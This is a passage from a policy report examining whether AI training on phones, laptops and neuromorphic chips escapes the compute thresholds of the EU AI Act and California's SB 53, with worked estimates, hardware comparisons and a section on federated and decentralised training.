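A phone is far too slow to pre-train a large model. NVIDIA used 164 billion tokens to train its 3-billion-parameter model for test-time training. At the iPhone's sustained speed of about 85 tokens per second, one phone would need 61 years to process them. Full training would take even longer, because that speed is for training adapters, which takes less computation. Sastry and colleagues were therefore right to doubt that phone chips would suit the training of powerful models, but phones can now make small changes to an existing model overnight.

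Some of the remaining limits come from software designed for inference. Apple's MLX, the framework in these tests, contained fast code for the backward pass through compressed weights, but the code had errors and no part of the framework used it. Geyko and colleagues repaired it, which made a complete run 1.47 times as fast and cut its energy use by a third. They checked ten other frameworks and found an equivalent in only one, which had added it in July 2026. Few developers seem to have needed training on phones until recently, so further easy gains are likely.

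Apple's rules for apps also limit training. On the test phone, an app lost access to the graphics processor within seconds of leaving the foreground, so the screen had to stay on for hours during training. Android is more permissive, and Apple could relax its rules in an update. Training at night while the phone charges would avoid the battery problem. Larger models are harder to accommodate. A model with 8 billion parameters fitted into the phone's memory only with texts of up to 256 tokens, and 99.7% of the reviews were longer.

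Phones on sale today don't use any of this for their built-in language models. Geyko and colleagues note that iOS and Android both include such a model, and that every user gets the same weights.

### Laptops

A laptop has more memory and better cooling than a phone. By the same calculation as before, a laptop with 64 GB could fully fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter model, using 24 to 36 GB for the stored numbers and the rest for activations. It could not fully fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model, because four two-byte numbers per weight would fill all 64 GB, leaving no room for activations.

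Adapters let a laptop train larger models, but activations can still use up the memory saved. On the blog johnoreilly.dev, a developer describes training an adapter for Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model with about 8 billion weights, on a 64 GB laptop. With four still images from a video in each example, memory use peaked at around 40 GB. With eight images, the laptop ran out of memory before finishing the first step. This is one person's project and not a controlled measurement, but it fits the pattern on phones, where the length of the examples mattered about as much as the size of the model.

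### Spikes and local learning rules

When they run a neural network, phones and laptops spend much of their energy moving weights between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. A neuromorphic chip reduces this movement by dividing its memory among many small cores, so each core stores the weights it uses.

Most of these chips run spiking neural networks. A unit in an ordinary network calculates a number every time the network runs. A spiking unit adds up incoming signals over time and sends out a brief pulse, or spike, only when the total crosses a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and each incoming spike adds 0.4, the unit fires after three spikes in quick succession. In many designs the total also leaks away, so three spikes spread over a long period would not make the unit fire.

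The computation is event-driven, so a core does work only when a spike arrives. When a security camera is pointed at an empty corridor, an ordinary network repeats all its calculations for every identical frame, while a spiking network connected to a sensor that reports only changes does almost no work until someone walks in. The saving is smaller when the input changes constantly.

Spiking networks can also learn with local rules, which change each connection according to signals available at its two ends. Backpropagation, the usual method, carries the error back through every layer, which is why activations take up so much memory.

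The best-known local rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If an input spike arrives shortly before the receiving unit fires, the input may have helped to cause the firing, and the connection gets stronger. If the input arrives shortly afterwards, it can't have helped, and the connection gets weaker. For an input that arrives first, a common form of the rule is:

change in weight = A × e^(−Δt/τ)

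Here Δt is the time between the two spikes, A is the largest possible change and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. If τ is 20 milliseconds, an input that arrives 5 milliseconds before the unit fires produces 78% of the largest change, and one that arrives 20 milliseconds before produces 37%.

This rule suits small chips because it needs no stored activations from other layers and no backward pass. But timing alone does not indicate whether the network's answer was right. Three-factor rules add a signal for success or failure, which the chip can send to the relevant units. Even so, this provides little information about how a connection deep in a large network contributed to a mistake, and backpropagation is still the standard way to train language models.

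### Intel's learning experiment on Loihi 2

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 can change its weights as it runs, using circuits in each core that apply local learning rules. In *Real-time Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025) used it to recognise household objects and other things a robot might see. They describe their system, CLP-SNN, as the first implementation of continual learning on this chip, although earlier researchers had trained its predecessor to recognise smells and gestures.

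CLP-SNN stores prototypes, which are typical examples of each kind of object. Each prototype is a list of 1,280 weights, and each input is a list of 1,280 numbers describing an image. The prototype most similar to the input fires first and stops the others from firing. If none is similar enough, the chip treats the object as new and copies the input into an unused prototype.

After each answer, only the winning prototype changes:

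change in w = α × r × (x − w × y)

In this rule, w is the prototype, x is the input and y is their similarity. The success signal r is +1 for a correct answer, which moves the prototype towards the input, and −1 for a wrong one, which moves it away. The learning rate α controls the size of the change.

An example with two numbers instead of 1,280 shows how the rule works. Suppose w is (1, 0), x is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 0.1. The similarity of w and x is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. After a correct answer, the prototype becomes (1, 0.08), which points slightly more towards the input. The last part of the rule keeps the prototype's length almost unchanged. Without it, prototypes would keep growing, and the chip would have to collect all their weights in one place to rescale them.

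The learning rate falls as a prototype builds up correct answers, so established knowledge becomes harder to overwrite. New objects get new prototypes. Together, these measures protect against catastrophic forgetting without replaying old examples.

The researchers used OpenLORIS, a set of robot-vision videos showing objects in 40 categories. In each round, the system processed one short clip from each category, frame by frame and in order, without repeating any frame. It classified 55.4% of test images correctly after one round and 90.0% after 25.

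They compared it with several methods on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. NCM keeps only one average per category. SLDA is a statistical method that also tracks how the 1,280 input numbers vary together.

| Method and hardware | Accuracy after 25 rounds | Time per update | Energy per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLP-SNN on Loihi 2 | 90.0% | 0.33 ms | 0.05 mJ |
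| Original CLP on the Jetson's GPU | 93.0% | 2.70 ms | 16.07 mJ |
| Original CLP on the Jetson's CPU | 93.0% | 1.19 ms | 9.38 mJ |
| SLDA on the Jetson's GPU | 95.7% | 23.2 ms | 281 mJ |
| NCM on the Jetson's CPU | 84.5% | 0.40 ms | 2.31 mJ |

The paper's headline figures, 70 times faster and 5,600 times more energy-efficient, are relative to SLDA. But CLP-SNN made more than twice as many mistakes as SLDA. The non-spiking version of the same algorithm is a fairer basis for judging the chip. Loihi 2 was about 8 times faster than that version on the Jetson's GPU and used about 320 times less energy. It was less than 4 times faster than that version on the Jetson's ordinary processor and used about 190 times less energy.

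The energy savings are still very large, though part of them may come from other differences, such as Loihi 2 working with 7-bit numbers and the Jetson with 32-bit ones. Hajizada and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned software might speed up the Jetson's GPU, and they did not count the time needed to move data on and off either device.

A larger limitation is that Loihi 2 trained only a single layer, with 300 prototypes and therefore 384,000 weights, on top of a conventional network whose weights stayed frozen. That network, already trained on a large image collection, converted each video frame into the 1,280 numbers. Training the top layer would let a robot learn to recognise its owner's favourite mug. But new prototypes might not be enough if the robot moved somewhere so different that the frozen network no longer picked out useful features. The researchers name learning in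 that network as a goal for future work.

Loihi 2 also has far too little memory for the language models that phones can handle. Each of its 128 cores has up to 128 KB of memory for connections, or about 16 MB for the whole chip. Just storing a model with 3 billion 4-bit weights would take roughly 90 chips.

### What NorthPole's 73-fold advantage measures

IBM's NorthPole is a better fit for language models. In September 2024, Modha announced in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* that a prototype server had generated 28,356 tokens per second with a 3-billion-parameter model. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) reproduces a much-quoted comparison with an NVIDIA H100, in which NorthPole produced 42.19 tokens per second per watt and the H100 produced 0.58, making NorthPole about 73 times more efficient.

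The 73-fold difference in efficiency compares a server of 16 NorthPole cards handling 28 requests at once with an H100 handling one. The server produced about 1,000 tokens per second for each of its 28 users, while the H100 produced 406 for its only user. The 16 cards drew 672 watts in total, close to the 700 watts assumed for the H100. NorthPole was therefore about 2.6 times as efficient per user, and multiplying that by 28 users gives 73.

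An H100 can also serve 28 users at once. Batching would greatly increase its total output while making each user wait only somewhat longer. With equal numbers of users, the gap would probably be much closer to 3 than to 73.

IBM compared NorthPole with the H100 at the GPU's fastest setting for a single user, and NorthPole was still faster while serving 28 users. This was a reasonable way to compare speed, and the result is impressive for anyone who needs very quick answers, but it is a poor estimate of how much energy the chip would save in general.

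The numerical formats also differed. Both systems stored weights at 4 bits, but NorthPole used 4-bit activations and the H100 used 16-bit ones. The 672 watts also cover only the cards. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole and Modha, 2025) describes a later system with 288 cards in a rack that uses 30 kilowatts, or 104 watts per card including the rest of the equipment, although that rack also ran larger models.

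More importantly for continual learning, all these figures are for inference. Modha calls NorthPole an inference chip, and DeBole and Modha pair it with "offline training algorithms", which implies that a model is trained elsewhere before IBM loads it onto the cards. There is no sign that NorthPole can update a language model's weights.

Kashif and colleagues use the 73-fold figure to argue that compute thresholds won't cover brain-inspired chips, and also warn that such chips learn continuously from their surroundings. Whether spikes count as regulated operations is a legal question for later. But their hardware evidence combines two different chips. Loihi 2 learns, but it trained only 384,000 weights in the Intel experiment. NorthPole runs language models with billions of weights but doesn't appear to learn.

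### Language models on brain-inspired hardware

DeBole and Modha's rack can run three copies of IBM's Granite 3.3, a model with 8 billion parameters. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* also suggests that the approach would extend to OpenAI's open models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. These are all ordinary language models trained in the usual way. They need a server or a rack because one NorthPole card has 192 MB of memory, enough for at most about 400 million 4-bit weights.

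Researchers have built larger spiking models, but not on spiking hardware. The best-known are the SpikingBrain models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, which a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced in September 2025. The team reportedly adapted existing open models and trained them on a cluster of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, so the spikes existed only in software. Researchers have reportedly run a language model with about 370 million parameters on Loihi 2, but they also trained it on GPUs first. Larger examples may have appeared since, and these details are worth checking against the original papers.

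If this pattern continues, language models will run on brain-inspired chips before they learn on them. Developers would still need datacenters to produce the weights. A robot might use a frozen language model to interpret instructions and a small layer like Intel's to learn new objects.

### A trillion parameters on 20 watts

Oak Lab wants to go much further. Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed launched the company in July 2026 with the goal of building a trillion-parameter agent that "learns and plans in real time" (quoted in The Decoder) on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. They have since repeated this goal in an interview with Sequoia Capital. Nobody has reached it yet, as The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* points out.

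The company's early research is on methods that learn from each observation as it arrives, without storing old examples. Standard training methods adjust all of a model's parameters after an error, so they also learn from random noise. Sutton and Javed's method, NetworkIDBD, is designed to credit only signals that help with prediction. The Next Web reports that NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in tests where the standard method learned the noise. That could make learning on a small device more efficient, but it is far from running a trillion parameters on 20 watts.

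In the iPhone experiments, training an adapter for a 3-billion-parameter model took 0.04 joules per token. As a rough estimate, if energy use grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would take about 13 joules per token, and 20 watts would be enough to train on one or two tokens per second.

This makes the goal look closer than it is. The iPhone updated only a small adapter, and it could use each weight it read for hundreds of tokens at once. An agent that learns one step at a time would have to read far more weights per token, unless it used only a small part of its network at each step. It would also need room to store its weights. Even at 4 bits each, a trillion weights take up 500 GB, about 40 times the memory of an iPhone 17 Pro.

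## Does learning on a device escape compute thresholds?

The training that a phone or personal computer can do falls far below every compute threshold in current law. How much this matters depends on what so little training can add to a model.

### One device for one year

Take a model with 8 billion parameters that learns from 100,000 tokens a day, a little more text than a novel. Over a year it trains on 36.5 million tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6PD, this takes:

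6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3.65 × 10^7) ≈ 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP

One day's learning takes 4.8 × 10^15 FLOP, so a year's takes about 1.75 × 10^18 FLOP. The EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP, is 5.7 million times higher than that yearly total. At 10^12 FLOP per second, roughly the speed that the iPhone in Geyko and colleagues' tests could sustain, the device would need 80 minutes for each day's learning.

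The calculation assumes that the device updates every weight, trains once on each token and replays no old examples. It also assumes more memory than a phone or a 64 GB laptop has. A phone could train only an adapter, which takes about four operations per weight per token instead of six. The table shows how much these assumptions matter. Its last two rows give the most computation a device could do by training day and night, first at the iPhone's speed and then at 10^14 FLOP per second, roughly what a high-end gaming card might sustain.

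| Learning on one device | FLOP in a year | Times below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, each token once | 1.8 × 10^18 | 5.7 million |
| Adapter only, each token once | 1.2 × 10^18 | 8.6 million |
| All weights, three passes, with as much old text as new | 1.1 × 10^19 | 950,000 |
| Non-stop at 10^12 FLOP per second | 3.2 × 10^19 | 320,000 |
| Non-stop at 10^14 FLOP per second | 3.2 × 10^21 | 3,200 |

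A single H100 running at half its peak speed could do the first row's year of learning in about an hour, for less than $2 at the rental price used earlier.

### Too small to count or too small to matter

One could conclude from these figures that the law misses the learning entirely. Nobody adds the compute used on users' devices to the model's total. After five years, two copies of the model might have learned very different things, but both would still have the compute figure their developer calculated at the start.

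One could instead conclude that the law is right to ignore this learning, because $2 of computation seems unlikely to turn a harmless model into one that could cause large-scale harm. If the base model was dangerous to begin with, its developer should already have crossed the threshold and taken on the resulting duties.

That last point does not hold for the models that devices can train. Suppose the developer pre-trained this 8-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, as many as in one of the European Commission's examples. That would take 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the 10^25 threshold. Reaching the threshold would take 208 trillion tokens. The developer would have the lighter duties of a general-purpose model's provider, but would not have to assess systemic risk on the basis of compute alone. Models that do cross the threshold are mostly too large to train on a phone or laptop,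 so the strictest duties will rarely cover a model that learns on a device.

A year of learning on the device would add only about a millionth of the base model's training compute. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider once the modification uses a third of that compute. Experiments are needed to find out whether a millionth can add much ability.

### What cheap training can add

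By 2023 there was good evidence that a little extra training can improve a model a lot. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after pre-training and measured each by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5 and some more than 20, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

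Some need far less compute than that. Teaching a model to answer questions with a web browser took about 0.01% of its training compute and brought a gain of more than 13 on one test. The fine-tuning that used the least compute in the review took about 0.001%. It used feedback on each step to train a model that checks mathematical solutions, and brought a gain of about 8. A gain of 6 would be enough for the 8-billion-parameter model to perform a task as if its developer had used 10^25 FLOP to train it.

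But the gains were often narrow. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at that task but none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other researchers' published results, and they have little confidence in any single estimate.

Newer scores collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, show the same pattern. One test, GPQA Diamond, consists of very hard multiple-choice science questions on which random guessing would score 25%. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 47%. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of it that scored 62%. DeepSeek made this version by distillation, which trains a smaller model on a more capable model's answers.

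That same month, researchers at Stanford and other institutions released s1-32B, also built from Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 59.6%. They reportedly trained it on 1,000 worked solutions for 26 minutes on 16 H100s. At half of the chips' peak speed, that is about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which equals seven years of the device's learning but only 1/800,000 of the EU threshold. Part of the improvement came from training the model to reason at greater length, so each answer takes more compute.

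Training an 8-billion-parameter model the same way would take about a quarter as much compute. If the device had enough memory, the training would last five weeks running non-stop at the iPhone's speed, or about nine hours at the gaming card's.

Distillation has also worked well at this size. In May 2025, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model scored 61% on the same questions, compared with 31% for OpenAI's GPT-4 in June 2023. Most estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so in under two years a model far below the EU threshold had overtaken one above it on this test.

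These successes depended on the training material. DeepSeek's distilled models and s1-32B learned from solutions that stronger models had written, while a personal device would learn mostly from its owner's messages, documents and corrections. The iPhone adapters learned people's tastes in products and films. Cursor needed billions of tokens of user reactions for improvements of a few percent. Ordinary use will therefore probably add little to a model's general ability.

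Someone who fed the device a thousand well-chosen solutions could add much more. Both kinds of learning might use the same number of operations, so a regulator could not tell from a compute total which had taken place. But a determined user does not need to wait for devices that learn by themselves, because they can already do this training on rented chips in less than an hour.

### What consumer hardware can run

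What a device can learn also depends on the model it starts with. According to Epoch AI, the best models that run on a single top-end gaming card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, perform as well as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

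That estimate dates from August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed no newer one in late November 2026. More recent figures cover open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) of any size. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed closed models by an average of four months. In October, it estimated that they lagged by six to seven months in hacking and related skills. Many of these models are too large to run on a gaming graphics card. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that most people who could download such weights can't afford to run the leading systems.

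Better small models have nonetheless made laptops much more capable. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that could run on Apple's most expensive laptop at the time. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of several abilities, rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's memory stayed at 128 GB. The developer Simon Willison considers 27 billion parameters an excellent size for a reasonably powerful laptop, and Alibaba and Meta have both released models of about that size.

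All of this improvement came from better models that developers trained in datacenters and users downloaded, not from learning on the laptop. Replacing the base model each year has probably added much more general ability than a year of learning from the laptop owner's text would have. The new models also tend to be too large to train fully at home. At 4 bits per weight, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 GB and fits on a gaming card with 32 GB of memory. Updating all its weights would take about 216 GB of memory, not counting activations, so the card's owner could train only an adapter.

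### Do spikes count as operations?

Kashif and colleagues argue that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to neuromorphic chips because spikes have no fixed conversion into floating-point operations. From NorthPole's results, they roughly estimate that these chips need 100 times fewer operations than an H100 for comparable accuracy. A regulator who counted operations might therefore overlook a powerful model.

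The paper's evidence is weaker than its argument. The paper defines FLOPs as operations per second, while the laws count the total operations used in training. The results from the NorthPole chip also come from inference, which training thresholds exclude regardless of the chip used.

One could still reasonably ask whether learning through spikes would count toward a compute threshold. On a digital chip, a spike that goes to 1,000 units causes 1,000 additions, and a local learning rule adds a few operations for each weight it changes. An engineer could count all these operations, but the total would depend on how many spikes the input caused, so a developer would find it harder to estimate before training.

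California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so the additions on a digital spiking chip would count towards that total. The EU's AI Act defines the operations it counts more narrowly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons). Loihi 2 learns with integers, so on a literal reading its learning would add nothing to the EU total.

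The same gap would apply to a model trained entirely with integers on an ordinary GPU, so the legal definition causes it, not the brain-like design. Analogue chips, which add electrical currents instead of digital numbers, might fall outside both laws.

At present, the amount of computation matters more than the wording of the law. If the learning system that Intel's researchers built on Loihi 2 compared every input with all 384,000 of its weights and learned without a break for a year, it would perform about 7 × 10^16 integer operations, less than a billionth of California's threshold. The system is also far too specialised to be a foundation model, which SB 53 defines as one with broad training data and a wide range of uses.

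The concern would become serious if someone trained a large, general model on neuromorphic hardware with a hundredth of the usual operations. Regulators already have to deal with efficiency gains on ordinary chips, but this one would be unusually large. EU law offers a partial remedy. When the Commission considers a model individually, the criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* allow it to judge training compute from the estimated cost, time or energy of training instead of a FLOP count. Energy would be a poor guide for neuromorphic chips, which are designed to use very little.

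Kashif and colleagues propose that chip makers publish how much energy their chips use per output on a standard test. This would help buyers compare chips, but an efficient chip can run either a harmless or a dangerous model.

### Problems that thresholds already had

Critics of compute thresholds made similar complaints before on-device learning became feasible. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made a broad case against thresholds in a 2024 essay, which Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises for policymakers. She argues that better data, fine-tuning and new designs can improve a model without more training compute, and that risk depends on the training data, the safety work and how people use the model, as well as on its ability.

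Her examples include Llama-3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. They show that a model's size is a poor guide to its ability, but they are weaker evidence about compute. Newer small models often train on far more text, so the difference in training compute can be much smaller than the difference in size. Cohere sells AI models and has a commercial interest in where a threshold is set. Still, her general point agrees with the evidence from distillation and from fine-tuning that uses little compute.

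Dean Ball, a policy analyst, is more concerned with incentives. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), he compares AI rules with the Dodd-Frank Act, which places extra duties on larger American banks. Banks generally want to grow, so many will accept more regulation to do so. AI companies, by contrast, already want to spend less on compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to cut it.

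Ball thinks this leaves regulators with two bad options. If they keep raising the threshold as frontier models use more compute, it will cover only the largest companies, which he believes already take safety seriously, while smaller companies soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they leave the threshold unchanged, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

Later figures support both halves of this argument. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Part of that fall comes from competition and cheaper hardware, so the fall overstates how much algorithms have improved. But a fixed threshold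 will still cover more and more models, while missing others whose abilities once required compute above the threshold.

Inference scaling, which means using more compute on each answer, causes another problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 10,000 times as much inference might then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26. The first model would fall below the AI Act's threshold and the second far above it.

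Ord adds that many methods of using extra inference stop helping after a certain point, and that extra inference helps most on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Counting inference towards the threshold would not solve the problem neatly, because the same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another.

A single device can make only limited use of inference scaling. A 1,000-token reply from the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP, or 16 seconds at 10^12 FLOP per second. A reply that used 10,000 times as much computation would take about 44 hours. Inference scaling is therefore a problem for compute thresholds mainly when someone has a datacenter or the money to rent part of one.

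Learning could make some of the benefit of that extra effort permanent. Ord describes how AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, used its neural network to guide a long search through possible moves, then trained the network to predict the results of the search. The improved network made the next search better, and DeepMind repeated the process many times. A home computer could do something similar overnight by working on programming problems, keeping the solutions that pass a test and training on them.

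This is probably the most important way in which on-device learning could go beyond existing efficiency gains. The owner would have a model that needed less searching each time. But the search and training together would still have to fit within the non-stop totals in the table. Most everyday tasks also lack a reliable test of whether an answer is right.

### When use adds ability

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) makes the most direct legal argument that continual learning would weaken compute thresholds. He notes that these thresholds rely on information from before a model's release, which becomes less reliable if people's use of the model can give it new abilities. There could also be at least as many different models as users, which he thinks might end regulation that classifies models.

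His argument depends on how much learning happens in practice. He acknowledges that continual learning may never arrive, or may amount to little more than a better memory. He also distinguishes changes in what a model can do from changes in what it tends to do, such as a user bringing back a bias that the developer had removed. Compute thresholds never predicted such tendencies well, even for models that don't change after release.

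The argument also does not depend on where the model learns, but the location affects whether anyone can calculate the total compute. If the model learns on the developer's servers, as Cursor's does, the developer can add every update to the total and notice when a version crosses a threshold. If it learns on users' own hardware, there may be no company with the information needed to calculate the total. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that current rules already rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. On-device learning might leave officials without even these self-reported figures.

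SB 53's compute total includes any later fine-tuning or other material modifications that "the developer applies". Training that a user does at home on a downloaded model therefore seems not to count. It is less clear whether training counts when the developer's software updates the weights automatically on the user's phone, since the developer designed the update but may never see it.

Many of the dangers in this debate do not require on-device learning. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. The model can do this with its weights unchanged, and anyone with enough hardware can run it outside Z.ai's control.

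On-device learning would differ from these existing problems mainly because the changes would be more routine and more private. Today, someone has to decide to fine-tune a model, find suitable data and often rent chips from a company that keeps billing records. A device that learned by default would change its model without any of those steps, and perhaps without its owner noticing.

### Changing the threshold or looking beyond it

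The EU and California both expect their thresholds to need revision. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Ansari notes that the Act has no formula for doing so. California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the Legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can check this.

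Revising the threshold can help with Ball's objection, but it can't bring on-device learning within the law's scope. To cover the example device after a year, a regulator would have to set the threshold below 2 × 10^18 FLOP, about what one datacenter chip computes in an hour. A threshold that low would also cover student projects and a vast number of harmless models.

Heim and Koessler see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the compute count for better algorithms, and in combining compute with capability tests or the number of users. Adjusting for algorithms would deal with much of the general efficiency problem, but it would help less with a personal device, where the value of a given amount of learning depends heavily on the data.

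EU law also lets the Commission look beyond compute and designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The European Commission's *Recital 111* lists factors such as the quality of the training data, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. In guidance on AI agents, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP can also contest the model's status with evidence about its capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

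These powers address much of Hooker's criticism, because in the EU the compute threshold creates only a presumption. They could also apply to a small model that learns on devices. Researchers at the JRC, the Commission's research centre, have proposed a way to measure a model's reach, since some risks grow with a model's number of users even if it is well behind the frontier. An assistant with modest capabilities that came with hundreds of millions of phones, acted for their owners and kept learning from them might qualify for designation because of its reach and autonomy.

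California's SB 53, which ties its duties to the 10^26 figure, has no obvious equivalent. The Legislature recognised the gap, writing in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be needed.

Designation works best when the concern applies to every copy of a model. The Commission could designate a base model because of what it can learn, and require its provider to assess that risk. But if a single copy gained a dangerous ability on one person's computer, neither the provider nor the scientific panel would have an obvious way to find out.

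## Could many devices learning together replace a datacenter?

One device learning for a year uses far too little compute to approach any compute threshold, but devices can pool what they learn. Phones have done this for years with very small models, through federated learning. More recently, several start-ups have trained large language models on computers in different places, connected over the internet. The largest completed run of this kind used datacenter chips and about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk.

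### Federated learning on three phones

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays on people's devices. In each round, a coordinator, usually a server belonging to the app's developer, sends the current model to a sample of phones. Each phone trains its copy on its own data, typically while charging, and sends back only the change in the model's weights. The coordinator averages these changes and adds the result to the shared model.

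The standard method, federated averaging, gives more influence to phones with more data. For three phones:

new w = w + (n₁d₁ + n₂d₂ + n₃d₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here w is a weight in the shared model, n is the number of examples on each phone and d is the change each phone's training produced. Suppose w starts at 0.50.

| Phone | Examples (n) | Change (d) | n × d | Number sent with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
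| A | 100 | +0.30 | 30 | 49 |
| B | 300 | +0.10 | 30 | 48 |
| C | 600 | −0.05 | −30 | −67 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 30 | 30 |

The average change is 30 / 1,000 = 0.03, so the weight becomes 0.53. Phone A's own data had moved the weight to 0.80, so averaging removes most of that change.

In this basic version, the developer never receives anyone's messages, but it can read each phone's update, which can reveal a lot about the text behind it. Secure aggregation, which produces the last column of the table, hides the individual updates too. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Here A and B share 7, A and C share 12, and B and C share 25. Phone A sends 30 + 7 + 12 = 49, and the masks cancel when the server adds all three phones' numbers. Real systems draw the masks from a range so large that a masked number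 reveals nothing, and they can still recover the total if a phone drops out.

Even the total can give someone away, for instance if only one person in a round typed an unusual name. Differential privacy limits this by capping the size of each phone's update and adding random noise to the sum. Its formal guarantee compares training with and without one person's data. For any possible result:

P(result with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the person) + δ

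Smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with one person's data as without it.

An auditor who works from the server's records has the same limits as the developer. With basic federated learning, the auditor can look for phones that send strange updates but can't see the data that caused them. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, so the auditor can't trace a bad one to a phone. Differential privacy makes it hard to find any one person's influence, though its cap on each person's contribution also makes it harder for one person to corrupt the model. In every version, the developer still has the shared model and can test it before sending it out. That makes federated learning much easier to oversee than learning whose changes never leave the phone.

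The best-documented large deployment of federated learning is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Google researchers reported in 2018 that its next-word model had about 1.4 million parameters and had learned from 600 million sentences on 1.5 million phones. Assuming ten words a sentence, the training took about 5 × 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 at half its peak speed could do in under two minutes. By 2024 Google reportedly had more than 30 keyboard models trained this way, still with only a few million parameters each. Newer deployments may be larger, but federated learning is meant to use private data without collecting it, and the phones' computing power is incidental.

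*Node Learning* (Kanjo and Aslanov, 2026) proposes removing the coordinator too, with devices learning continuously and swapping knowledge directly with others nearby. A roadside camera that measures traffic might share what it has learned about motion with a device that tracks pedestrians. The devices need not share a model, in which case an auditor would have no central version to test. The paper sets out a concept and leaves large-scale testing to future work.

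### Training one large model over the internet

Decentralised training pools participants' hardware to train a model that would be too large or take too long for any one of them to train alone. The data is usually public web text that participants download, so privacy matters less.

Large AI companies also spread training over several sites, which they can link with dedicated fibre. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example and argue that policymakers should treat such training separately from projects that pool many contributors' hardware. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt training run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Such a run would be far easier to monitor than one spread across home computers, because each site would still be a large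 building.

The main obstacle for everyone else is communication. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that in an ordinary datacenter run, the chips update one another several times a second. Home internet connections are much too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. One update would take about eight days, and the full training run would take about 5,000 years.

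The usual solution is to synchronise less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the overall change:

shared change = average over sites of (weights at the last exchange − weights now)

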